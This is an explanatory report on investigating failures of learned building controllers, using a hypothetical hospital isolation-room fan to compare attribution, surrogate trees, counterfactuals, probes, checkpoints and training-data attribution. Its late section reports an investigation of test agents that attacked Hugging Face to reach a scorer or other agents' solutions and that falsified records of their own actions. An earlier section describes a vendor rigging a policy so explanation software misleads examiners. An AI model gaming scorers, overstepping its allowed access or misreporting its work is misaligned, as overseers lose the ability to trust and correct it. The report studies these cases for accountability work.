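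Researchers disagree about whether SHAP suits reinforcement learning. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) reject it as unstable because a policy's behaviour depends on sequences of states and actions, not on independent contributions from each input. They report no test of this. The objection has little force for a single command from a policy without memory, since the fan speed at 02:10 depends only on the two inputs at 02:10. It is stronger when someone uses SHAP scores to explain performance over time. Engelhardt and colleagues found that inputs with high scores often mattered for overall performance, but with notable exceptions in tasks where a small change of action can be catastrophic. Controlling the isolation room is such a task, because when electricity is expensive, a further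 drop of just over two percentage points in fan speed puts the room below its required suction.

### Averages that hide the incident

Analysts often rank inputs by averaging the size of each input's scores over many decisions. This ranking describes typical behaviour, and the ranking at an unusual moment can be the reverse.

Suppose the isolation-room controller makes 8,640 decisions in a 30-day month. Electricity is expensive for eight hours a day, and the sensor sticks at 9 Pa during just one of those hours in the month. Relative to the first baseline, the price scores 8 points in each of 2,880 decisions, and the sensor scores 24 points in each of 12. The averages over all the month's decisions are 2.67 points for the price and 0.033 for the sensor. Ranking the inputs by these averages makes the price 80 times as important as the sensor, although the sensor accounts for three-quarters of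 the drop at 02:10.

Published rankings of input importance have the same limitation. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues applied SHAP to a learned strategy for the central cooling system of a metal-processing plant. The strategy cut energy costs by 29 per cent in training and 15.7 per cent in a validation year, compared with conventional rules. Temperatures and other internal thermal conditions dominated its decisions, while the electricity price and the weather had little influence. An investigator could not use this result to rule out the price as a cause of one strange decision at that plant.

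Stieger's TU Wien thesis, *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studied a controller with 37 inputs, trained in a simulated multi-zone office. Stieger scored the inputs using integrated gradients, which add up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the actual values. Carbon dioxide readings scored far higher than any other input. Stieger attributes this to carbon dioxide indicating whether people are present, which is reasonable, but the scores don't show that the network uses the readings for that purpose.

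*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, an earlier study of a learned driving controller, plots the scores at every time step instead of averaging them. That is closer to what an investigator needs after an incident. But Engelhardt and colleagues warn against misreading sharp changes in such plots, which could happen with the second fan policy above. If its sensor is already stuck at 9 Pa when electricity becomes expensive, the sensor's score jumps from 0 to −16, and an investigator might look for a sensor fault at a moment when the reading didn't change.

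### Fitting a simpler model

A *surrogate* is a model fitted to imitate the controller and simple enough for people to read. In building studies it is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action.

To fit a tree, engineers collect a table of observations and the actions the policy took. For a numerical action, the algorithm tries many possible questions, such as "is the supply air below 13 °C?", and keeps the one that best separates high actions from low ones. More exactly, it chooses the input and the threshold that minimise

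Σ (u − ū₁)² + Σ (u − ū₂)²

where the first sum covers the actions in one group, the second covers the actions in the other, and ū₁ and ū₂ are the two groups' averages. The algorithm then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a limit on depth or on group size. The final groups are called leaves, and the tree's answer in each leaf is the average action there.

The algorithm would produce a tree with a single split from an ordinary month of data in the isolation room. The tree sets the fan to 72 per cent when electricity is expensive and 80 per cent otherwise. This matches the policy on every decision made with a working sensor. At 02:10, however, the tree gives 72 per cent, while the policy gives 48. If the sensor had been stuck for just that one decision in the month, the tree would match the policy 99.99 per cent of the time but differ from it by 24 percentage points on the decision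 under investigation.

Adding the incident to the data may not help. Suppose the month includes the full hour of stuck readings, and the engineers require at least 100 decisions in each leaf. Twelve decisions are too few for a leaf of their own, so they join the other expensive hours, and the tree's answer there falls from 72 to 71.9 per cent. The engineers would do better to run the policy on many invented inputs close to the ones at 02:10 and fit a simple model to those. In this case they would obtain

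u = 110 − 6m − 8h

which is exact for readings above 5 Pa. It is wrong elsewhere, since it gives 92 per cent for a reading of 3 Pa with cheap electricity, when the policy gives 80. A local surrogate should therefore come with the range of inputs over which somebody has checked it.

### Trees fitted to building controllers

The building studies measure how well a tree performs when it runs the building in place of the original controller. Cho and Park (2021), in *Explainable RL and Rule Reduction for Better Building Control*, trained a network to cool an office in South Korea that has two chillers with ice storage and 18 heat pumps. They trained it on a model built from data and fitted a tree with at most four questions on any path and at least 100 samples in each leaf.

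In *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis*, Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025) used a simulated five-zone office in Turin's July weather. Every half hour, the learned controller set the chilled water temperature, the cooling valve opening and the position of a damper that mixes outdoor air with returned air. A separate tree for each setting produced 7 rules for the water temperature, 9 for the valve and 6 for the damper. A typical rule sets the water to 11 °C if the supply air is below 13 °C and the damper serving the middle of the building is more than 68 per cent open.

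Butt and colleagues trained battery controllers for a campus office building with solar panels in Karlsruhe, using about three months of measurements from 2024. A decision tree imitated their best controller and chose only whether to charge the battery, discharge it or leave it idle.

| Study | Measure | Learned controller | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Park | Energy saved over three days | 31.9% | 29.1% |
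| Razzano and colleagues | Energy used in a month | 938 kWh | 967 kWh |
| Razzano and colleagues | Temperature outside the comfort range | 0.6 °C | 4.1 °C |
| Butt and colleagues | Reward, with existing control at 0 | 568.49 | 29.34 |

The trees in the first two studies used nearly as little energy as the networks they imitated, but that doesn't mean they made similar decisions. In the South Korean office, the tree used 12.5 per cent more energy in the chillers than the network did and 12.3 per cent less in the heat pumps. In the Turin simulation, the tree used only 3 per cent more energy than the network, but its temperature violations were almost seven times as large. Those violations were still well below those of two conventional control sequences, so the tree could be a good controller, but it is a weaker guide to why the network did something at a particular time.

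A tree can behave differently from the network it was derived from. One of the Turin rules, which the algorithm derived from the network's behaviour, set the chilled water to 14 °C. The rule never applied once the tree controlled the building, because the tree's earlier decisions changed the building's temperatures and the conditions for the rule never arose. Razzano and colleagues also fitted and tested the trees on the same simulated July, which is an easier test than a new season would be.

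The battery tree lost about 95 per cent of the network's reward, perhaps partly because it reduced a continuous charging current to three choices. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that such trees are approximations and can't replace the networks. They also fitted a tree to records of the building's existing control. That tree scored −1,420.42, against 0 for the existing control, so someone reading it to understand that control would be reading rules that perform very differently.

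Stieger had records from the simulated office but no access to the simulator, and so tested how closely decision trees imitated the network. One tree chose the same control strategy as the network 90 per cent of the time in the final year. Another predicted the setpoints with an average error of about 0.8 °C across the four zones. But the error was 0.32 °C in one zone and 1.81 °C in another, so the overall average is a poor guide to the error in a particular zone. The zone figures are also averages over a year, so they don't show how large the error was for a single decision.

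None of the studies in this section, whether they use trees or attributions, explains an actual failure. They describe a controller's normal behaviour, mostly in simulation, and the people who fitted the explanations already considered it successful. The studies offer some evidence that engineers can summarise a learned controller in a few rules, but none that the summary holds when a sensor breaks.

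### The smallest change that would have kept the room safe

A *counterfactual input* is an altered version of the actual input that would have led to a different action. Investigators usually look for the closest one. If x is the actual input, x′ the altered one and d a measure of the distance between them, the task for the isolation room is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to u(x′) ≥ 70

where 70 per cent is the lowest safe fan speed.

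Changing the price alone doesn't work. With cheap electricity and a reading of 9 Pa, the fan runs at 56 per cent and true suction is −1 Pa, so air still leaks out of the patient's room. Changing the reading alone does work, provided it falls to 5⅓ Pa or less:

80 − 8 − 6 × (5⅓ − 5) = 70

If only the reading changes, it has to fall by 3⅔ Pa. If the price changes as well, the reading has to fall by only 2⅓ Pa, to 6⅔ Pa. Changing both is the smaller change if the price change counts for less than 1⅓ Pa. Otherwise, the answer is to change only the reading. No measurement can determine how many pascals a price change should count for, so investigators should report both results.

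Both are also physically impossible for a working sensor, because suction in this room never exceeds 5 Pa. At 5 Pa, the nearest possible reading, and with the price unchanged, the policy runs the fan at 72 per cent, which is fast enough. Any lower reading has the same effect, so this policy would have kept the room safe at any reading the room could produce.

The limit of 5⅓ Pa also depends on the equation for the room. If each percentage point of fan speed changed suction by 0.30 Pa instead of 0.25, the fan would have to run at about 71.7 per cent, and the highest safe reading would be 5.06 Pa.

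In a larger controller, impossible combinations of inputs are harder to recognise. For example, a search on the chiller controller might find that the action changes when one thermometer reads half a degree lower while a second, which should agree with it, stays the same. That input describes a faulty thermometer, not a different state of the plant. Engineers can add such relationships to the search as constraints, but only if they know about them.

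Changing an input can also have a different effect from changing the building. Lowering the recorded suction from 9 to 5 Pa in a replay makes the fan speed up, but the fan would not have responded to a real drop in the room's suction that night, because the sensor would have kept reading 9 Pa.

An earlier study that Stieger reviews used surrogate trees, Shapley values and counterfactual examples to explain a learned ventilation controller, and identified humidity and the time of day as important to one of its actions. Combining these methods is sensible because a tree may show the controller's usual rule and a counterfactual may show where a single decision departs from it, but all three can give an incorrect account of what the controller computed.

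### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the controller computed. It differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation sounds to someone who knows buildings. For example, blaming the electricity price for the slow fan is plausible but mostly wrong.

Most of the building studies check whether their explanations are plausible. Butt and colleagues, for example, assess their explanations against domain knowledge and leave testing them with people to other researchers. This can catch absurd explanations, but the decision under investigation may itself have been absurd. An investigator who rejects an explanation because no sensible controller would behave that way could be rejecting the correct one.

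Adding a language model can make the problem worse. Zhang and Chen used one to write explanations from Shapley values for a predictive controller in a virtual small office. In an example they present as a good result, the outdoor temperature had a negative score, meaning that it lowered that prediction of cooling energy. The generated text presented this as evidence that hotter weather requires more cooling and described the findings as consistent with common sense. The claim about weather is true of most buildings, but it doesn't follow from a negative score. Zhang and Chen credit the language model's knowledge of building physics for such explanations. With that knowledge, the model could generate the same fluent paragraph about a network that had learned something quite different.

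Another warning sign is that methods can disagree about the same decision. The simplest alternative to Shapley values is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. Some analysts multiply the gradient by the input's value. At 02:10 the methods give these results:

| Method | Sensor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, baseline m = 5, h = 0 | −24 | −8 |
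| Gradient | −6 per pascal | −8 per unit of h |
| Gradient times input | −54 | −8 |
| Tree fitted to an ordinary month | Not used | −8 |

The gradient ranks the price above the sensor only because of the units. If the network received the reading divided by 10, the sensor's gradient would be −60. Gradient times input assigns the sensor 54 points, although the fan slowed by only 32. These calculations are all correct but measure different things, so someone who calls them all "importance" will report contradictory findings.

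Stieger found a disagreement of this kind in a standard test task, in which software moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Gradient times input ranked the cart's position first of four inputs, while a decision tree ranked it last. To test which ranking was more useful, Stieger trained new controllers without the input that each method had ranked last. Dropping the position, which the tree had ranked last, did no harm. Dropping the pole's angle, which gradient times input had ranked last, made one of two types of controller fail. In the lunar-lander task, however, the ranking from gradient times input was more useful.

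Retraining without an input tests whether the task requires that input, which isn't quite the same as whether the original controller used it. The original may have relied on the cart's position even though a new controller can manage without it. Butt and colleagues also retrained their battery controllers without individual inputs. Removing humidity reduced the reward of one type from 568.49 to 32.5 but raised that of another from 222.94 to 342.13. An investigator who wants to know what the installed controller relied on has to test that controller, not a newly trained one.

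Stieger's test on the office controller comes closer. Stieger kept the nine inputs with the highest importance and replaced the other 28 with their averages, without retraining the controller. It still chose the same strategy 97 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that the 28 inputs seldom affected that choice. But averaging an input that matters only at extreme values would also seldom change the controller's output. For example, replacing the isolation room's sensor reading with its average would change no fan speeds over an ordinary month.

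A saliency map for a game-playing agent highlights the parts of the screen to which the agent is most sensitive. Stieger mentions maps suggesting that an agent playing Pong attended to the ball. Researchers later tested such interpretations by altering the games, and the agents did not always respond as the maps had suggested. A building engineer can test a saliency map the same way, by changing a highlighted input and running the controller again.

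### Explanations that someone has manipulated

A vendor could also design a policy to produce a harmless-looking explanation, because Shapley values depend on runs with artificial combinations of inputs, some of which never occur in normal operation. For example, the isolation-room policy never receives m = 9 and h = 0 when the sensor is working.

Suppose the vendor adds a line of code that returns 80 per cent for that combination instead of 56. The command at 02:10 is still 48 per cent and every ordinary decision stays the same, but the scores change:

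sensor = ½ × [(80 − 80) + (48 − 72)] = −12

price = ½ × [(72 − 80) + (48 − 80)] = −20

Altering one answer makes the price look like the main influence. Researchers have used the same trick to build classifiers that make biased decisions on real cases but harmless ones on the artificial cases that explanation software generates.

The hash from 02:10 would reveal a line added only for the examination, but not one that was already there. Investigators could look for an earlier line by running the policy on neighbouring inputs. At 8.9 Pa with cheap electricity, the policy returns 56.6 per cent, so a jump to 80 per cent at 9 Pa would be hard to explain except as a patch. A more careful vendor could alter the outputs for a whole region of inputs, which would take more runs to detect.

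### Using attributions as hypotheses

People who defend attribution can accept nearly all of these criticisms, because they only mean the scores to suggest what to test by replay. An attribution of 24 points to the sensor suggests that the fan would have run at 72 per cent if the reading had been 5 Pa and the price the same, and one replay confirms this. If the price were to blame, the fan should return to about 80 per cent when electricity is cheap. In the replay it runs at 56 per cent, which rules out that explanation.

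In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) combined gradients and SHAP values with tests of the policy on hand-made inputs, including extreme ones absent from its training. Their controller runs simulated industrial air compressors and used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller. In this setting, air pressure and the demand forecast dominated its decisions. They don't claim that this is enough for safety-critical use, and call for more research on rare and adversarial conditions first.

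Running the controller directly on chosen inputs is the most useful part of that procedure for an inquiry. In the isolation room, as the pressure reading rises while electricity stays expensive, the controller holds the fan speed constant up to 5 Pa and then lowers it by 6 points for each further pascal. An engineer can understand that result without knowing what a Shapley value is. The method requires no baseline, and anyone with the same policy file can repeat it.

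Attribution still saves work when there are many inputs. A controller with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs to examine, and a ranking can show which to try first. The investigators should vary the inputs from their values at the time of the incident, not from their ordinary values. The second fan policy slows the fan only when the reading is high and electricity is expensive, so changing either input alone from its ordinary value has no effect. Starting from the values at 02:10, restoring either input to its ordinary value returns the fan to 80 per cent.

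The defence works only for investigators who can run the policy. If a vendor sends the hospital a chart of attribution scores but refuses to let an examiner run the policy file, the hospital has hypotheses it cannot test. The hospital would learn more by choosing ten inputs and asking the vendor to run them in front of an independent examiner and hand over the resulting fan speeds.

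## Looking inside the controller and back at its training

Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that white-box access in principle allows techniques such as activation analysis, comparison of weights and attribution to training data, though a model's size and the available tools can limit them. An examiner with this access can therefore do more than run the policy on chosen inputs. The numbers inside the network can help explain why the policy chose 48 per cent at 02:10, and older versions and training data can help explain why training produced a policy that would choose it.

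### Probes and interventions

An *activation* is a number that a network computes on the way from its inputs to its output. A *probe* is a simple model, often a weighted sum, that investigators fit to predict some quantity from the activations. If it predicts well on new data, the activations contain information about that quantity. In an *activation intervention*, investigators change some activations while the network runs and see whether the controller's action changes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes two such interventions, setting an activation to zero and replacing it with its value from another run.

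A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information. Suppose the isolation-room policy is a small network with three internal units, a, b and c:

a = max(0, m − 5),  b = h,  c = m

u = 80 − 6a − 8b + 0 × c

At 02:10, a is 4, b is 1 and c is 9. A probe can recover the sensor's reading perfectly from c, but c has a coefficient of zero. Patching c with 3, its value in an ordinary run where the sensor works and electricity is expensive, therefore leaves the fan at 48 per cent. Patching a with 0, its value in the same run, raises the fan to 72 per cent. The sensor's reading affects the fan only through a.

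An intervention shows that a number affects the policy's output, but not what the number represents. The policy responds to a as if it measured spare suction. In this room, though, a is above zero only when the sensor is reading too high, so a probe could use it to detect a sensor stuck above 5 Pa and be right every time. An investigator might then label it "sensor fault" and wrongly report that the network had recognised the fault and ignored it.

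Testing one unit at a time can also miss a cause. If the network held two copies of *a* and used the larger, the fan would stay at 48 per cent when either copy was set to zero and rise to 72 only when both were. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites earlier research that found this problem in methods that rank components one at a time. A policy with 64 internal units has 2,016 pairs, few enough to test them all.

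Interventions are less reliable as repairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that changing activations may suppress a symptom without changing the computation that causes it, or disrupt other behaviour. A vendor that offers to fix a policy this way should have to show how the altered policy responds to readings other than the one at 02:10.

### A game-playing network that plans ahead

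In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both methods on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network's designers gave it no explicit model of how the board responds to moves, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

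The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They fitted probes to predict these directions, or "never", on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Each of the simplest probes read only the 32 activations belonging to one square, so it had little capacity to work out a plan itself. The probes on activations did far better than similar probes fitted to the raw board, which suggests that the network had already computed where the player and boxes would go. The predictions from activations also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, giving the network more time to compute.

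To test whether the agent uses the information the probes found, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added a probe's coefficients for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its coefficients for the correct direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random coefficients of similar size.

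| Route changed | Layer of the network | Success with the probe's coefficients | Success with random coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network uses these activations to choose its route. The control is essential because, in most rows, random changes alone sent the agent the long way in almost a third of the levels, and the results varied widely between sets of random coefficients. The 56.2 per cent in the fourth row is therefore less impressive than it would look without the control. Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in another game and type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

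### What would carry over to a building controller

A short search found no study that used probes or activation interventions on a learned building controller. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports relatively little work of this kind even on robots.

The procedure should also work on a building controller, and it is easier with a small network. The temperature forecaster in Ali and colleagues' hotel system has only about 14,000 coefficients for each group of equipment. An examiner could intervene on every unit of a network that size in minutes, without touching the building.

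A building investigator would probably learn less from probes than the Sokoban researchers did, who could check every prediction against the agent's next moves. To probe for true suction in the isolation room, an investigator would need a record of it, but the room's only permanent sensor was stuck. Many other useful quantities, such as the electricity price, are already inputs, so finding them in the activations would prove nothing.

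*From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) proposes a method closer to ordinary control engineering. It treats the activations as the state of a system and approximates the network with a linear model around one operating point. An engineer can then see which units respond to a small change in the inputs and how strongly each affects the output. As with gradients, the engineer has to use the values from the incident as the operating point, because a linear model built around the isolation room's ordinary reading of 3 Pa would show that the sensor has no influence on the fan.

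Looking inside a controller is most useful when it has memory, because its action then depends on more than the current inputs. The hotel system's valve controller summarises the measurements, actions and rewards from its last 20 steps (100 minutes). An examiner could replace that summary with one from an ordinary night and see whether the valve command changes.

Timing may matter in such a test. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied networks with memory in mazes and simple video games. Once a network had adapted to a task, its memory settled into a repeating loop and soon returned to that loop after a disturbance. If building controllers behave similarly, a copy of the memory saved the next morning may contain no trace of what was unusual at 02:10. But Li and colleagues attribute the loops partly to the games restarting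 repeatedly, and a building never restarts that way.

### Why training produced this policy

The network slowed the fan because it multiplied the excess reading by 6. Before the hospital accepts a repair, it also needs to know why training produced that multiplier. If the vendor removes the behaviour without finding its origin, the next retraining may bring it back.

An error in the reward is one possible origin. Suppose the developer used

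r = −u/100 − 10 if suction is below 2.5 Pa

so that fan energy costs a little and an unsafe room costs a lot. If the software takes suction from the sensor, a speed of 48 per cent at 02:10 earns −0.48 and a speed of 80 per cent earns −0.80. The unsafe action gets the better score. If the software uses the true suction, which a simulator can supply, 48 per cent earns −10.48. A controller that learns in the real building has no such access to the truth, so its reward can fail together with its sensor.

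A correct reward isn't enough if the simulator leaves out sensor faults. When simulated sensors never stick, the reading always equals the true suction, so training never penalises the policy for relying on a reading of 9 Pa. Slowing the fan may even have been the right response during training. Suppose the vendor also trained the policy on tighter rooms, where a fan at 80 per cent produces 9 Pa. When electricity is cheap, the policy slows the fan to 56 per cent, which saves energy and leaves a safe 3 Pa in such a room, but the same speed reverses the pressure in the hospital's room.

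Adding stuck sensors to the simulator helps only if they are common enough. Let q be the share of 9 Pa readings in training that are false. With cheap electricity, a speed of 56 per cent earns −0.56 on average, minus 10q for the times when the room is unsafe. Running at 80 per cent always earns −0.80. Slowing the fan therefore still scores better whenever

10q < 0.24, or q < 2.4 per cent

If a developer made one reading in a hundred false, they could truthfully say that training included sensor faults, but the policy would still learn to slow the fan. A larger penalty would lower the threshold. A policy with memory might do better, because it could learn to discount a reading that stays perfectly steady.

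The training data may also have contained no readings above 5 Pa, in which case the response to 9 Pa was an extrapolation that neither the data nor the reward had tested. If so, retraining the policy several times with different random seeds would help explain the response. Widely varying responses to 9 Pa would suggest that the original response was an accident of training. If every run responded the same way, that would suggest a cause the runs share, such as the data or the structure of the network.

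Simulators can also get cause and effect wrong. The first version of the hotel system learned in a simulator that predicted the next temperature from similar moments in the building's records. The existing controls had opened the cooling valves when rooms were hot, so on some units the simulator reproduced the association between an open valve and a hot room rather than the valve's cooling effect. Its energy figures also reflected past energy use rather than the simulated action. Ali and colleagues first added physical rules to the simulator, then later abandoned it and trained directly on recorded data.

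Real data can mislead a controller too. In the house trial of Mulayim and colleagues, the learned controller used the temperature of air returning to the equipment, but it could act only by changing the setpoint of a thermostat that had its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often stopped the equipment early, so the house used less energy than the policy had predicted, and the controller learned from biased records of what its actions did. The researchers had deliberately accepted this mismatch to get better temperature data.

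### Comparing saved versions

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a policy saved during training or at an update. If the vendor has kept them, investigators can extend the replay of neighbouring versions further back and find when the behaviour appeared. Suppose the isolation-room vendor supplies four monthly versions:

| Version | Fan speed at m = 3, h = 1 | Fan speed at m = 9, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| March | 72% | 72% |
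| April | 72% | 72% |
| May | 72% | 48% |
| June, in use at 02:10 | 72% | 48% |

The behaviour began with the May update, although nobody could have noticed it from the room's ordinary records. The investigators can now ask what the vendor changed between April and May. If it changed the reward, the simulator and the data together, comparing the two versions can't show which change or combination caused the behaviour. The vendor would have to retrain the April version with one change at a time, and then with combinations if no single change reproduced the behaviour.

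Comparing the coefficients directly is less useful, because the number of coefficients that differ doesn't show how much the behavior differs. In the small network above, changing only the coefficient on a from 0 to −6 makes the room unsafe, while swapping two internal units along with their connections changes many coefficients but no fan speeds.

Bush and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints, taken every million moves in the first part of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra computing time only once the probes could read its plans well. This suggests that the agent uses the plans, but two abilities can improve together without one causing the other, so the interventions are better evidence.

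The second version of the hotel system keeps learning. It makes up to 10,000 updates each night, scores the new policy using Sundays held out from training, and can then replace the old policy file between two decisions. Its status page shows which version is in use, which would help an investigator. But the score would not reflect a sensor fault that did not occur on any of those Sundays.

Training in that system also discourages large differences between each new policy and the one in use. This makes a sudden change less likely, but small changes can add up. A policy whose response to 9 Pa fell by one percentage point a night would go from 72 to 48 per cent in 24 nights, even though each version would differ only slightly from the last. Investigators should therefore compare the version from the incident with both the previous night's version and the one the hospital originally approved.

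### Tracing an action to training data

*Training-data attribution* is an attempt to find the training records that led a policy to take a particular action. The most direct method is to remove a record, retrain the policy and see whether the action changes. A year of five-minute decisions contains 105,120 records. If retraining takes one hour, testing every record this way would take 12 years on one computer. Removing one day of records at a time would take about 15 days, but would identify only the day responsible. *TREX* (2026) describes earlier work that reduced the computation by training smaller policies with whole sequences of experience removed.

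*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) studies a very simple agent that drives a simulated car. The agent uses a table, not a neural network, to score each action in each of a limited number of situations, and every experience adjusts one score. The researchers saved all 344,627 adjustments from the last part of its training, so they could repeat the learning without chosen experiences and get the exact table that would have resulted.

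The full agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. It reached the goal from none of them when the researchers removed its bad experiences, such as leaving the road, or when they kept those experiences but removed their penalties.

They then examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of these altered agents failed, and searched for the smallest set of bad experiences that had led the full agent to choose differently. In 46 of the 47, removing those experiences or their penalties made the full agent choose the action that led to failure. A single experience was enough in 25. In one case, the agent steered left and braked because driving straight on in the same situation had taken it off the road in training episode 435. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed a decision.

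Irfan and colleagues note that the method holds the rest of the log fixed. In a new training run, an agent that had not experienced the crash in episode 435 would have behaved differently afterwards and collected different experiences. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats this effect as central to data attribution, because in reinforcement learning each experience changes both the policy and the data the policy later gathers.

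Neural networks add another difficulty because each record adjusts many coefficients at once. Most methods estimate a record's effect without retraining. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) scores each record by comparing the direction in which it pushed the network's coefficients with the direction that would make the action under study more likely. The score is positive if the two directions match. The method covers only one round of training. *RL-IF* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by tracking influence across rounds.

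Recent tests suggest caution about such scores. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a language model a behaviour, so the true cause was known, and checked whether attribution methods could find it. Ranking training steps only by how much each adjusted the model, ignoring the behaviour, did more than four times as well as chance. On two of three training runs, this ranking matched or beat the best method aimed at the behaviour. Results for individual records also changed from run to run. A vendor that presents a single attribution result should therefore show that it beats this kind of ranking and holds up across repeated training runs.

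None of these methods would find the cause of the isolation room failure if the cause was something missing from the training data. An attribution method ranks only the records that exist. If the simulator's sensors never stuck, the method would still rank some ordinary night first, and an investigator might waste weeks on it.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Some AI systems write out their reasoning before they act. According to Ali and colleagues, a review of 66 studies found that language models are still at the research stage for controlling heating and ventilation on their own, and are better suited to supporting other controllers. If a language model slowed an isolation-room fan, investigators could read its reasons in plain English, which a network that outputs only fan speeds doesn't provide.

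The largest public example of using such reasoning to infer motive comes from cyber-security. In July 2026, agents that the AI developer OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

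The investigators used AI software to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's automatic scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
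| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. METR considers these two motives hard to tell apart. Many agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside what their task allowed.

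The reasoning was especially useful where an agent acted on a mistake. Agents had worked out the answers that the scorer would accept, but kept working because they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI had not built it to do. An investigator with only a list of actions would have had trouble explaining why an agent with the right answer didn't submit it.

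The motive figures are best treated as rough. The investigators had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. They made them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Agents had also falsified some entries about their own actions in about 7 per cent of transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, and METR isn't sure why.

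The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

It is also uncertain how faithfully such text describes the computation behind an action. In earlier experiments, language models often changed their answer to match a hint that researchers had slipped into the question, but didn't mention the hint in their reasoning. Other experiments suggest that written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve the task without writing out the steps. Both findings come from older models and mostly from short tasks, so neither gives an error rate for agents that work for days. The agents wrote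 openly about cheating, which makes deliberate concealment less likely in those passages, but they may not have written down every influence on their decisions. METR also had no access to the main model involved, so its investigators couldn't rerun it with part of the reasoning changed.

A hospital with access to its agent could run that test. Suppose a language-model agent slows the isolation-room fan to 48 per cent after writing that suction is 9 Pa, far above the required 2.5. The investigators can rerun it with a reading of 5 Pa. If it still slows the fan to 48 per cent but now gives the electricity price as its reason, its original explanation was incomplete or wrong. They can also keep the reading at 9 Pa and delete the sentence about suction before the agent chooses a speed. If the speed stays the same, the agent didn't need that sentence, though it may still have used the reading.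 Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, the investigators would need to run each version many times and compare how often the agent slows the fan.

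## Establishing what caused the failure

Replays and tests on a network's internal units can explain why the policy chose 48 per cent, but not what caused air to leak into the corridor, because the leak depended on more than the policy. The sensor was stuck, electricity was expensive, nobody had configured a minimum fan speed, and the hospital had approved the controller without seeing how it responded to false readings. An inquiry has to decide which of these were causes.

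### The but-for test

Courts test for a *but-for cause*, a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. To apply this test, investigators change one factor, leave the rest of the night as it was, and work out what would have followed. For the isolation room, they run the policy to get a fan speed and put that speed into the room's equation.

| Change to the night of the failure | Fan speed (%) | True suction (Pa) | Does air leak out? |
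|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | −3 | Yes |
| Working sensor | 72 | 3 | No |
| Cheap electricity | 56 | −1 | Yes |
| Policy that ignores readings above 5 Pa | 72 | 3 | No |
| Fixed minimum fan speed of 75 per cent | 75 | 3.75 | No |

The stuck sensor, the policy's response to high readings and the missing minimum speed were each a but-for cause. The electricity price was not, because the room would still have been 1 Pa above the corridor even if electricity had been cheap.

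Attribution nevertheless assigned a quarter of the drop in fan speed to the price. The two results differ because attribution divides up the drop, while the leak depends only on whether the fan falls below 60 per cent, the speed at which suction reaches zero. If the sensor had stuck at 7.5 Pa, attribution would still have assigned 8 points to the price. But the fan would have run at 65 per cent with cheap electricity and 57 per cent with expensive electricity, so the price would have been a but-for cause of the leak.

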